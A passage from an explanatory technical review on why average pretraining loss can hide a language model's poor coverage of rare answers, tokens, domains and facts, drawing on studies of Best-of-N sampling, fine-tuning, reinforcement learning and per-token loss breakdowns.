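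*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compares transformers with equal or nearly equal pretraining loss. An adversarial training procedure, designed to find a bad solution, produced a model that did more than 6 per cent worse on a later task than a normally trained model with almost the same loss. Bad solutions of this kind therefore exist and training can reach them, but in this case the researchers had to seek one deliberately. Under ordinary training, larger models did better than smaller ones at equal loss, and accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. A model with a mean excess of 0.05 nats might have an excess of 0.05 or 5 nats on a group that makes up a millionth of its corpus, and both figures are consistent with every theorem above.

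## Whether rare correct answers stay within reach of sampling

If software can check a program or a proof, a developer can sample a hundred attempts from a model and keep one that passes. The model only has to give correct answers enough probability that one is likely to appear among the hundred. Log loss heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to things that occur, so one might hope that minimising it would ensure at least this.

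### The coverage profile

Fan Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure neglect with what they call the coverage profile. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the true probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ for the model's. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim p}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of true responses that the model underrates by a factor of $N$ or more, so despite the name, a lower value is better. Suppose a prompt has three possible true answers:

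| Answer | True probability | Model's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 180 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 |

The model assigns its remaining 4.45 per cent of probability to answers that never occur. Only B has a ratio of 100 or more, so $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.09. C is rarer than B, but the model underestimates its probability by only a factor of two.

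The KL divergence is the mean log ratio over true responses, which is 0.43 nats here. $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of true responses whose log ratio is at least $\ln N$. The coverage profile, which is $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ as $N$ varies, therefore describes the high-loss tail of the distribution whose mean is the KL divergence. Neither the profile nor the KL divergence can be computed directly for real text.

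### Why coverage decides whether Best-of-N works

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses and returns the one that a checker scores highest. If the checker only marks responses right or wrong, the success rate is pass@N, the chance that at least one of the $N$ is right. For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability $s$, pass@N is $1-(1-s)^N$.

If B is the only correct answer in the example, a hundred draws from the model include it 4.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a single draw from the true distribution. If C is the only correct answer, a hundred draws from the model include it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a single draw from the true distribution.

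Fan Chen and colleagues prove that this connection is general. Good coverage is necessary because a task's correct responses could be exactly those whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of $2N$ or more. The model gives these responses at most $1/(2N)$ of their true probability, so the chance that $N$ draws include one is at most half their true probability. Best-of-N's success rate is therefore lower than that of a single draw from the true distribution by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. This task is a worst case, and a model with poor coverage may still do well on others.

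In the other direction, if $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, then $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ draws from the model are enough to come within $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ of the success rate of one draw from the true distribution, on any task. For a single prompt, suppose we keep each of the model's draws with probability $p/(Mq)$, or always if that ratio exceeds one. The kept draws follow the true distribution except on responses that the model underrates by more than a factor of $M$. On average we keep at least one draw in $2M$, so after $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ draws the chance of having kept none is at most $\varepsilon$. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 921 draws bring the example model within 10 percentage points of the success rate of one true draw on any task.

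The true distribution must also contain correct answers. If only a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, the share of correct responses to which the model gives too little probability may be up to ten times the share among all responses.

### Long responses and infinite divergence

The KL divergence does limit the coverage profile. For $N$ above $e$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

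In the example, the bound is 0.43/3.61, or about 0.12, not far above the actual value of 0.09. But the KL divergence is for the whole response, so an excess loss of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 2,000 tokens. The bound then rules nothing out until $N$ reaches about $10^{44}$, and it guarantees a $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ below 10 per cent only after about $10^{435}$ draws.

It is hard to keep KL divergence from growing with response length. Fan Chen and colleagues construct a family of models with a single parameter. For any method that uses $n$ training examples to choose a model from this family, the KL divergence can be at least $H/(4n)$ in at least a quarter of cases, where $H$ is the response length.

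Coverage depends on how the excess is distributed across responses. If one response in twenty had an excess of 2,000 nats and the others had none, the mean would still be 100 nats, but $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ would be 5 per cent for any practical $N$. If every response had an excess near 100 nats, the model would assign every response a probability too low by a factor of about $e^{100}$.

Even then, Best-of-N can work, because the profile compares the probabilities of exact texts, whereas a correct solution can be worded in many ways and a checker accepts them all. Fan Chen and colleagues therefore also define an answer-level profile, which adds up the probability of every line of reasoning that ends in the same answer. This profile is never higher than the one for exact texts and can be much lower.

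A case with two outcomes shows how much KL divergence and coverage can differ. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.001, and the model adopts the frequencies in its training data. In a sample of 1,000 trials, there is a 37 per cent chance that the rare outcome never appears. The model then gives it a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. Since this can happen at any sample size, the expected KL divergence is infinite too. Yet $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ can't exceed 0.001, because that is the true probability of the missing outcome. With 10,000 trials, there is a 93 per cent chance that the model gives the rare outcome more than half its true probability, which makes $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ zero.

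This result is reassuring about most outcomes, but the model may still assign effectively no probability to the rare one. The coverage profile is an average over prompts and responses, so the last section's division by a group's share applies to it too. A $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ of 0.001 is compatible with a model that gives almost no probability to any correct answer for one prompt in a thousand. The profile is a good measure of whether unusual answers to typical prompts remain available, but a much weaker measure of how the model handles unusual prompts.

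### What maximum likelihood achieves

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* states that maximum likelihood tends to produce good coverage even when the KL divergence is very large. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each time a model underrates a training response by a factor of $N$, it loses $\ln N$ nats to the true distribution on that example.
2. If the true distribution is among the candidates, the model with the highest likelihood must do at least as well on the training data as the true distribution does.
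3. A wrong model can make up its losses only by fitting chance patterns in the other examples, and these gains are limited. If they come to at most 50 nats in total, the model can underrate at most ten examples by a factor of 100, or five by a factor of 10,000.
4. With enough data, the share of responses that the model neglects in training is close to the share it neglects in new data.

The argument depends only on whether the model underrates a neglected response by more than a factor of $N$, not on how much more, so the bound avoids the length penalty that affects the KL divergence. For simple models with $d$ parameters and $n$ examples, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most about $d/n$ times factors that grow only logarithmically with length. It also shrinks as $N$ rises, although part of it may not shrink until $N$ is enormous. Fan Chen and colleagues therefore claim that coverage generalises faster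 than cross-entropy.

The theorem assumes independent pairs of prompts and responses and an optimiser that finds the exact maximum. Above all, it assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, which no one expects of a transformer and web text. Step 2 fails without this. Suppose every prompt has two equally likely answers, and training must choose between two imperfect models:

- A blurred model gives the answers probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82 on 99 per cent of prompts and is exact on the rest.
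- A lopsided model is exact on the 99 per cent, but on the rest it gives one of the answers a probability of one in a million.

The blurred model has an excess loss of 0.26 nats and the lopsided model has 0.06, so with enough data maximum likelihood will pick the lopsided model. Yet the blurred model gives every answer at least a third of its true probability. Fan Chen and colleagues prove a general result from a similar pair of models. They also show the problem is much milder for convex model classes, but neural networks don't form such classes.

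The same paper proposes two remedies. The first is a tournament between saved copies of a model, called checkpoints. The developer compares each checkpoint with every other, counting the held-out responses to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability, and chooses the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. This requires no knowledge of the true distribution, and the guarantee holds even if no checkpoint matches it. The second remedy is to rescale each training step by the size of its gradient. In a simplified linear model, plain gradient descent has worse coverage on longer responses because some prompts produce gradients that grow with length. Keeping training stable then requires steps so small that the model learns other prompts slowly. Rescaling provably removes this dependence on length, but the proof doesn't extend to transformers.

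### When the loss falls and coverage worsens

Fan Chen and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that had to find a path through a layered graph. Each graph had four valid paths, of which the data used only one. In 90 per cent of graphs a rule based on odd and even node numbers picked the path, and in the other 10 per cent the opposite rule did. A hidden feature of the graph determined which rule applied, but it was too complicated for the model to learn. They pretrained the model on a balanced mixture that also included graphs with randomly chosen paths, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture. During fine-tuning the KL divergence fell steadily, while coverage and success over many samples improved at first and then got worse. Choosing a checkpoint with the tournament gave better results under repeated sampling than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

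An idealised calculation shows how this can happen. If a model has learned both rules but can't predict which applies, assigning each path a probability of 50 per cent gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. Shifting the probabilities to 90 and 10 per cent lowers the divergence to 0.33 nats and raises the chance of being right at the first attempt from 50 to 82 per cent. This improves calibration, but on the minority graphs it cuts the chance that eight draws include the right path from 99.6 to 57 per cent. The damage is limited, since a hundred draws would still almost certainly include that path.

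In another experiment the responses had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate steps, and 5 per cent of the graphs followed a rule that the model couldn't learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile hardly changed. These results agree with the theory, but the coverage profile stayed low partly because total failure on 5 per cent of prompts can add no more than 0.05 to it.

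In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Feng Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect in a larger model. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition maths problems, training it to state the answer with no reasoning. Over four passes through the data, pass@1 on new problems rose from 4.4 to 7.4 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 65.2 to 44.5 per cent. The model had come to assign very high probability to its top answers, most of which were wrong, so extra samples tended to repeat the same mistakes. The effect was much weaker when the training data included worked solutions. Pass@64 then rose from 51.2 to 61.7 per cent by the third pass and slipped to 60.9 per cent by the fifth.

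Feng Chen and colleagues explain the result by comparing two models on two problems. A confident model is certain of the right answer to one problem and of a wrong answer to the other, so its success rate is 50 per cent however many times it is sampled. A hedging model gives each right answer a probability of 10 per cent, so it will almost certainly solve both problems if it is sampled enough times. But log loss also favours the hedging model, because its loss is 2.3 nats on each problem, while the confident model's loss is infinite on the problem it gets wrong. The harm in the experiment therefore probably came from overfitting, with the loss falling on problems the model had already seen but not on new ones. Overfitting is less likely in pretraining, which usually goes through the corpus about once.

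Feng Chen and colleagues also tried a loss that rewards finding the right answer at least once in $N$ draws. This loss nearly stops raising an answer's probability once it exceeds about $1/N$. In training on worked solutions with $N = 64$, it raised pass@64 after five epochs from 60.9 to 64.3 per cent and lowered pass@1 from 9.9 to 7.8 per cent.

In all these cases, loss fell and coverage worsened during fine-tuning on narrow, skewed or repeated data. Loss and coverage seem to improve together when the amount of pretraining varies. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and tested them on puzzles. For a fixed computing budget, the balance of model size and data that gave the lowest validation loss was also close to the best for pass@1 and pass@16.

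### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Coverage matters for later training as well as for sampling. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, that problem provides no signal. With four attempts per problem, at least one is correct 4 per cent of the time if each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and 34 per cent of the time if each has a 10 per cent chance.

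Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by changing how likely open models were to produce a particular film quotation before reinforcement learning began. When the reward was all or nothing, models already likely to produce the quotation learned quickly, while models trained to avoid it never learned. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation about 3.5 per cent of the time and succeeded after a delay, while Qwen3-1.7B initially produced it about 0.5 per cent of the time and failed. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't establish a threshold. A response with a probability of 0.5 per cent appears about once in 200 draws, so Qwen3-1.7B might well have succeeded with more attempts.

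The limit also depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues report that a reward with partial credit, such as one based on how many letters differ from the target, can teach behaviour that had almost no probability under the base model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final outcome is rewarded, improving much on the base model may require exponentially many checks in the worst case. It also notes that the implications of the coverage profile are less clear for reinforcement learning than for Best-of-N.

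*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the coverage account in a language model, though it isn't independent, because four of its five authors also worked on *The Coverage Principle*. Its method fine-tunes a model as usual but skips the responses in each batch whose loss has fallen most since fine-tuning began. On a version of the graph task, this gave a higher cross-entropy and a lower pass@1 than ordinary fine-tuning, but a much higher pass@8. With OLMo-3 7B, an open model, pass@16 rose in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, in one case from 24 to 41 per cent, while changes in pass@1 were mixed.

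Malladi and colleagues then applied the same reinforcement learning to both kinds of checkpoint. In all five comparisons, the checkpoint from the new method ended with a higher pass@1, by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, its pass@1 was lower than the standard checkpoint's before reinforcement learning (51.4 against 53.0 per cent) but higher afterwards (73.5 against 69.6), so choosing the checkpoint with the better initial pass@1 would have led to the worse final model. The experiments support using pass@16 as a guide to how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning, but they concern fine-tuning and don't show that a different pretraining loss would help.

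In the chess experiments, pretraining loss also predicted pass@1 after reinforcement learning. For the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16, and using the same computation for more pretraining could raise it more. On hard puzzles, however, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before. Shen and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter language model on mathematical text, and longer pretraining again led to better results after reinforcement learning.

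### Found once or found reliably

A response with a probability of 1 per cent has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a hundred draws, but someone who takes the first answer will miss it 99 times in a hundred. The image model from the last section is an extreme example, since it produces noise in 99 of every 100 draws. Measured against the good model it contains, its coverage profile $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is zero for every $N$ above 100. The coverage profile measures how much probability true responses have lost, but not whether that probability went to harmless variants or to serious mistakes.

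Models can also have the correct answer to a factual question available but rarely give it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on three sets of such questions. The trained models were well ahead with up to 64 samples, but their lead shrank as the number approached 256. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning added few new facts and mostly made it easier to retrieve those the model already held at very low probability. Before this training, a user who couldn't check the answers would have had little use for them, since the correct one was mixed in with many wrong ones.

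High success over many samples can also come from guessing. If every answer is a whole number below 1,000, a program that picks numbers at random has a 98 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 4,000 draws. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes pass rates over many samples as a natural stand-in for coverage but an imperfect measure of reasoning. A lucky success is far less likely when the checker examines every step of a proof than when it checks only a final number.

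## Loss broken down by token, word and domain

The theorems allow a model's excess loss to occur almost anywhere, and nobody can compute a coverage profile for real text. But researchers can record a trained model's loss on every token of a held-out text and group the tokens by frequency, document type or size of loss.

### Frequent and rare tokens

Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MiLe Loss*, used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and the validation set of the Pile, a large English corpus. They divided the vocabulary into three groups by how often each token occurs. The most common tokens make up 80 per cent of the text, those of medium frequency 15 per cent and the rest 5 per cent.

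| Token frequency | Share of text | Perplexity | Loss in nats | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 4.4 | 1.48 | 69% |
| Medium | 15% | 13.9 | 2.63 | 23% |
| Low | 5% | 15.8 | 2.76 | 8% |

The perplexities come from the paper's text (its table prints values about 2 per cent lower), and the last two columns are calculated from them, assuming perplexity has its usual definition. Loss rises steeply from common to medium tokens but hardly at all from medium to rare ones. Rare tokens have nearly twice the loss per token of common ones but account for only a twelfth of the total loss.

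*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) added up a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model's loss for each vocabulary item, using text from a hundred large websites. Common items had a lower average loss than rare ones but a higher total, and 5 per cent of the vocabulary accounted for about half of all the loss.

Su and colleagues take the gap between common and rare tokens as a sign that models see rare tokens too seldom to learn them properly. That may be part of the explanation, but a perfect predictor would show a gap too, because an unlikely word has a high loss even when its probability is exactly right, as "Biscuit" did earlier. Su and colleagues use a similar example to argue for a new training loss. After "I like playing", a good model might give "basketball" a probability of 0.18, because football and golf are also possible. The example applies equally to their measurement of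 the gap.

Sorting losses by the token that came next can also mislead. As in the earlier coin example, a model can have a lower loss than the perfect predictor on outcomes whose probability it overestimates. A model that assigns too much probability to common words will therefore look better than it should on those words, and the resulting higher loss will appear only on the rare ones.

### When models learn rare tokens

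Unpredictability alone would explain why rare tokens have high loss, but it would give models no particular reason to learn them late. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked the loss of a million individual tokens, each in its own context, through pretraining. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times on 5.1 billion tokens of English web text, varying the random initialization and data order, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. They counted a token as learned once its smoothed loss had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest point. They measured forgetting by adding up all the rises in the smoothed curve.

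The models learned frequent tokens earlier than less frequent ones, reached a lower loss on them and forgot them less. Their predictions for frequent tokens also varied less from run to run. After 100 steps, 99.8 per cent of the tokens they generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. Their predictions came closest to individual token frequencies at around 1,000 steps, and after that they resembled the statistics of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences in turn.

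A token's frequency by itself explained only 8.3 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Its predictability from the previous four tokens explained another 14.9 per cent, so a common word in an unusual phrase can be forgotten more easily than a rare word in a stock phrase.

While the average loss falls smoothly, the loss on single tokens can jump. Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens that were among the 5 per cent most forgotten but ended among the 5 per cent with the lowest loss. For 92 per cent of them, the loss had suddenly risen by more than 1.7 nats and then recovered. These jumps weren't specific to one run, since a token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93 per cent of other tokens.

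Both measures can be misleading. As Chang and colleagues point out, a model may "forget" a token because it has shifted probability to other words that are more likely, which improves its predictions overall. Some tokens also seem to be learned early when the model never learns them, because their loss is lowest while the model is still copying overall frequencies and then rises. In 96 per cent of 122 extreme cases of this kind, the model never did more than 5 per cent better than random guessing.

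### Whether all domains improve together

Splitting the loss by type of document avoids the problem of sorting by outcome, because the document's type is known before the next token. Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma to split loss this way. It contains text from 546 domains, including individual subreddits, academic fields and programming languages, with about 100,000 tokens per domain in each of its validation and test sets. They also trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each. The models differed in their training corpus but shared a tokeniser and most other settings. Except for code, the researchers removed training documents that overlapped with the test text.

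Larger models and longer training improved the loss on nearly all domains. So there is little sign that models usually buy a lower average by getting worse at some kinds of text. But this holds less well for text that the corpus leaves out. Three of the six models learned only from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, after filters had removed most material that wasn't ordinary prose. On some domains their perplexity was enormous, and in places it rose as training went on:

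| Training corpus | Domain | Perplexity | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | arXiv papers, with LaTeX code | 391,171 | 12.9 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | Max, a language for programming music | 21,652 | 10.0 |
| mC4-en | Max | 1,409 | 7.3 |

The C4 model did worse on arXiv papers than uniform guessing, which would have given these models a loss of about 10.8 nats per token. The subject matter didn't cause the high loss, since a model with this perplexity on arXiv papers could have a perplexity of 14 on a second collection of academic papers with different formatting. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the filters had removed whole kinds of text, such as LaTeX and code, from the training data. A validation set drawn from the same filtered pages would also have contained hardly any of this text, so the usual held-out loss would not have revealed the problem.

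The three models trained on more varied sources, including books, papers and code, had no such gaps, and the differences between them stayed nearly constant throughout training. The only exception was that one model's perplexity jumped at its last checkpoint, shortly after a brief instability.

The choice of average matters here too. Suppose one of seven domains has a perplexity of 391,171 and the other six have 14 each. Averaging the perplexities gives about 55,900, whereas averaging the losses and then exponentiating gives about 60. Paloma averages perplexities across domains, which makes a single extreme value obvious but gives almost no information about the other six domains.

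Differences between domains are harder to interpret than differences between models on one domain. Posts on the social network Gab had high perplexity, while long threads from the forum 4chan had low perplexity. Magnusson and colleagues attribute this mainly to length, because a short post gives the model little context. A domain may therefore have a high loss only because its documents are short or varied.

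### Comparison with a known distribution

Measuring how much of the loss on rare text is excess requires knowing the true probabilities. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as the language to be learned, so that they could compute the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained new models, both transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network), on a million sentences of this output and compared the new models' probabilities with the exact ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

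The new models underestimated the probability of most sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the error. Underestimation on average is expected because the average error here is the KL divergence, which is positive for every imperfect model. The increase with rarity is more informative, although sentence length partly explains it, since long sentences tend to be improbable and also accumulate more small errors. However, LeBrun and colleagues found that the error grew faster than in proportion to the log probability, which a constant error per token wouldn't produce.

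A model trained repeatedly on the same million sentences matched their true probabilities almost exactly, whether they were common or rare, but still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences. When training used fresh data at every step, up to 30 million sentences, the error shrank at first and then levelled off for most of the distribution.

The models did not overestimate the probability of the most common sentences, so the missing probability must have gone elsewhere. LeBrun and colleagues next damaged the test sentences by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, up to 30 times each, and scored the resulting 15 million strings. After a few changes the model no longer underestimated the strings' probability, and after more it overestimated it. The model therefore gave too little probability to unusual but well-formed sentences and too much to nonsense. This fits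 the asymmetry of log loss described earlier, since a model can spread some probability over strings that never occur while barely raising its average loss.

These models were small, and their task was easier than real pretraining because a network of the same type generated the language. LeBrun and colleagues caution that real language probably has more structure than their artificial one. The errors were worse when the researchers made the language more predictable, which suggests that the ease of the task doesn't explain them. The study is therefore good evidence that trained models can have real excess loss on rare sentences, but its figures don't apply to models trained on trillions of tokens.

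### Rare words in meaning and grammar

A sentence with a rare word can have a high loss even if the model has fully learned how the word is used. Tests with pairs of sentences avoid this problem by checking only whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence than to an incorrect one. One such test, *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025), exchanges words between sentences, so that "The cat is sleeping on the mat" becomes "The boat is sleeping on the mat". Other items exchange inflected forms, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", or break the agreement between a noun and the words around it. Random guessing gives a score of 50 per cent.

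They tested eight model designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. Because these corpora are small and public, the researchers could count how often each model had seen each word. They grouped the words by this count, from a single occurrence to more than 512. Accuracy fell sharply from the most frequent group to the rarest, most of all for meaning:

| Training words | Test | Fall in accuracy (points) | Spread among models, rarest group relative to most frequent |
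|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Meaning | 31.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 million | Inflection | 19.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 million | Agreement | 12.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 million | Meaning | 29.1 | 3.8 |
| 100 million | Inflection | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 million | Agreement | 7.9 | 1.3 |

The last column shows the gap between the best and worst model on the rarest words, divided by the same gap on the most frequent words. In all but one row the models differed more on rare words, and for meaning after 100 million words the gap was 3.8 times as wide. A test dominated by common words would therefore make these models look more alike than they are. A ceiling effect may explain part of the difference, since models that all do well on common words have little room to differ. Different training objectives may also explain some of the spread, because only two of the eight designs are ordinary next-token predictors and the others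 learn wholly or partly by filling in hidden words.

Accuracy was well above chance even for words that occurred once in training. At equal word counts, models trained on 100 million words were more accurate on rare words than models trained on 10 million, presumably because they had learned more about the surrounding words.

A test of larger models seems to contradict this. White and Arase replaced the words in an existing set of grammar tests with words of chosen frequency (*Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, March 2026, not peer reviewed). For example, "Irene hired that man" became "Irene revitalized that procurator", and the incorrect version of each had "those" instead of "that". The common words occur about 4 to 100 times per million words of English, and the very rare ones about 16 to 100 times per billion.

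| Model | Original words | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80.4% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.6% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 70.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 74.9% |

The total loss on the sentences rose steadily as the words became rarer, but accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 2.2 points from common to very rare words. Replacing words, even with common ones, lowered accuracy by about 7 points, probably because the new sentences often made little sense. The effect also varied with the kind of grammar. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for agreement between a noun and a word like "that", but rose by 2.8 points for sentences that contrast "tough to work with" and "likely to work with".

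The two results conflict less than they appear to. White and Arase tested only grammar, and Algayres and colleagues found that frequency had its weakest effect on grammatical agreement. To detect that "those procurator" is wrong, a model has to identify "procurator" as a singular noun, which it may be able to do from the word's form without having learned its meaning.

"Rare" also means different things in the two tests. A word that occurs once in 10 million words has a frequency of 100 per billion, at the top of White and Arase's very rare range, but it would appear about 100,000 times in a corpus of a trillion words. A model may need a certain number of examples of a word, whatever share of the corpus they make up, in which case a large model could handle words that a small one can't. We can't tell from White and Arase's test whether this is true, because their models don't come with word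 counts for the training data.

For the larger models, the loss on a sentence rose sharply as its words became rarer, but the models' grammatical ability, which should depend on the words, barely changed. Someone who saw only the loss would have overestimated how much rare words harm it.

### The median and the tail

Another approach is to examine the distribution of losses across tokens, regardless of what the tokens are. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) compare the mean loss with the median and the 95th percentile. In two experiments, they found that the median tracked a model's performance more closely than the mean did.

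In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 120 invented facts about fictional places and people. They trained it on 20 phrasings of each fact and tested it on ten others. From the fourth pass through the data to the twelfth, the mean loss on the test answers rose by 60 per cent, from 0.216 to 0.346 nats, but accuracy fell only from 87.7 to 84.8 per cent. The median loss was already close to zero and kept falling. Over all twelve passes, the median loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the rate of wrong answers, compared with 0.27 for the mean.

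These correlations overstate the median's usefulness. The median was lowest at the twelfth pass, so choosing a checkpoint by it would have given a less accurate model. The mean and the 95th percentile were both lowest at the fourth pass, which was the most accurate. The mean exaggerated the damage but correctly indicated its direction. Many of the highest losses came from fill-in-the-blank phrasings such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats", after which the model gave a question mark a higher probability than the answer. The model got the same facts right when the question took another form, but these would still be failures for a user who phrased questions that way.

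The second experiment used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The teacher and students each had 34 million parameters, and the teacher had learned from TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories. Some students learned from the teacher's full distribution, and others only from its 40, 15 or 5 most probable tokens at each position, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 200 story continuations by each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

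| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student had the worst mean but the best median and the best score. Its lead over the student that learned from the full distribution was statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher was not.

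The mean and the median moved apart because the loss fell slightly on most tokens and rose sharply on a minority. Suppose the teacher's five most probable tokens have a total probability of 0.8, so that rescaling multiplies each by 1.25. A student that learns these targets perfectly has a loss 0.22 nats lower than the teacher's whenever one of the five appears. But its target for every other token is zero, so the loss can be huge when one of those appears, which happens a fifth of the time if the teacher's probabilities are accurate.

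The measured losses fit this account. Loss exceeded 10 nats on 0.4 per cent of tokens for the teacher and 2.9 per cent for the top-5 student. Those 2.9 per cent add at least 0.29 nats to the student's mean, which is more than the whole difference between its mean and the teacher's, so in this case the mean strongly reflects the tail.

The judge's scores can't show that this tail is harmless. A loss above 10 nats means a probability below one in 22,000, and a genuine continuation of 128 tokens, the length the judge read, would contain three or four such tokens on average. The student would therefore practically never write most of the stories in the corpus. The judge saw only what the student did write, and a story can be good without unusual words. Every model also sampled from only its 40 most probable tokens at each step, which removed most of the remaining differences in the tail. The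 student's poor coverage would show up if someone needed one of the unlikely continuations. Guo and colleagues recommend keeping the mean for judging how well a model represents rare tokens, and reporting the median and the 95th percentile beside it.

The disagreement also seems to depend on unusual training. In a set of 18 checkpoints from models trained on actual next tokens, with different sizes, learning rates and training times, the mean and the median ranked 96 per cent of pairs the same way. The mean's correlation with the judge's score was −0.98. Among the 15 checkpoints of the teacher and its students, the mean and the median agreed on only 51 per cent of pairs. So for ordinary pretraining, at least of small models on simple stories, the mean predicted the judge's scores as well as the median did.

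### Scoring only the tokens that need distant context

We can't tell whether a token matters from its frequency or the size of its loss. LongPPL, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to select the tokens that matter for testing how well models use long documents. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a reference model scores each token twice, once with the full context and once with only a nearby chunk. A token is selected if the full context clearly lowers its loss and the resulting loss isn't still high. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the selected tokens alone. In the García Márquez phrase discussed earlier, the start of Melquíades' name is the sort of token that distant text helps predict, while "one" is not.

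*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that ordinary perplexity on long texts did not track how well models understood them in several studies, and that LongPPL tracked their understanding well. LongPPL's advantage depends on the task. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 on short reasoning texts with Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

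The line between tokens that need distant context and tokens that don't is also less sharp than LongPPL implies. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context lowered the loss on more than 40 per cent of tokens in almost all settings. LongPPL keeps only tokens with a large gain from distant context, and some documents have very few of them. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention* skips documents with fewer than ten such tokens because their scores occasionally jumped to extreme values.

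Dropping tokens that stay hard even with the full context removes much of the irreducible loss, which comes from tokens that no context would make predictable. It also removes tokens that the reference model could have predicted if it had used the document better. A stronger model's LongPPL would therefore be the same whether or not it found the clues that the reference model missed.

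## Accuracy on rare facts and rare tasks

Users care more about whether a model's answers are true than about its loss. For some kinds of fact, a model that predicts text well will regularly state falsehoods, and a theorem gives a lower bound on how often this happens.

### Facts that nothing else predicts

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so if the corpus never mentions it, a model can only guess. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. They contrast them with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule that a model can learn from other examples.

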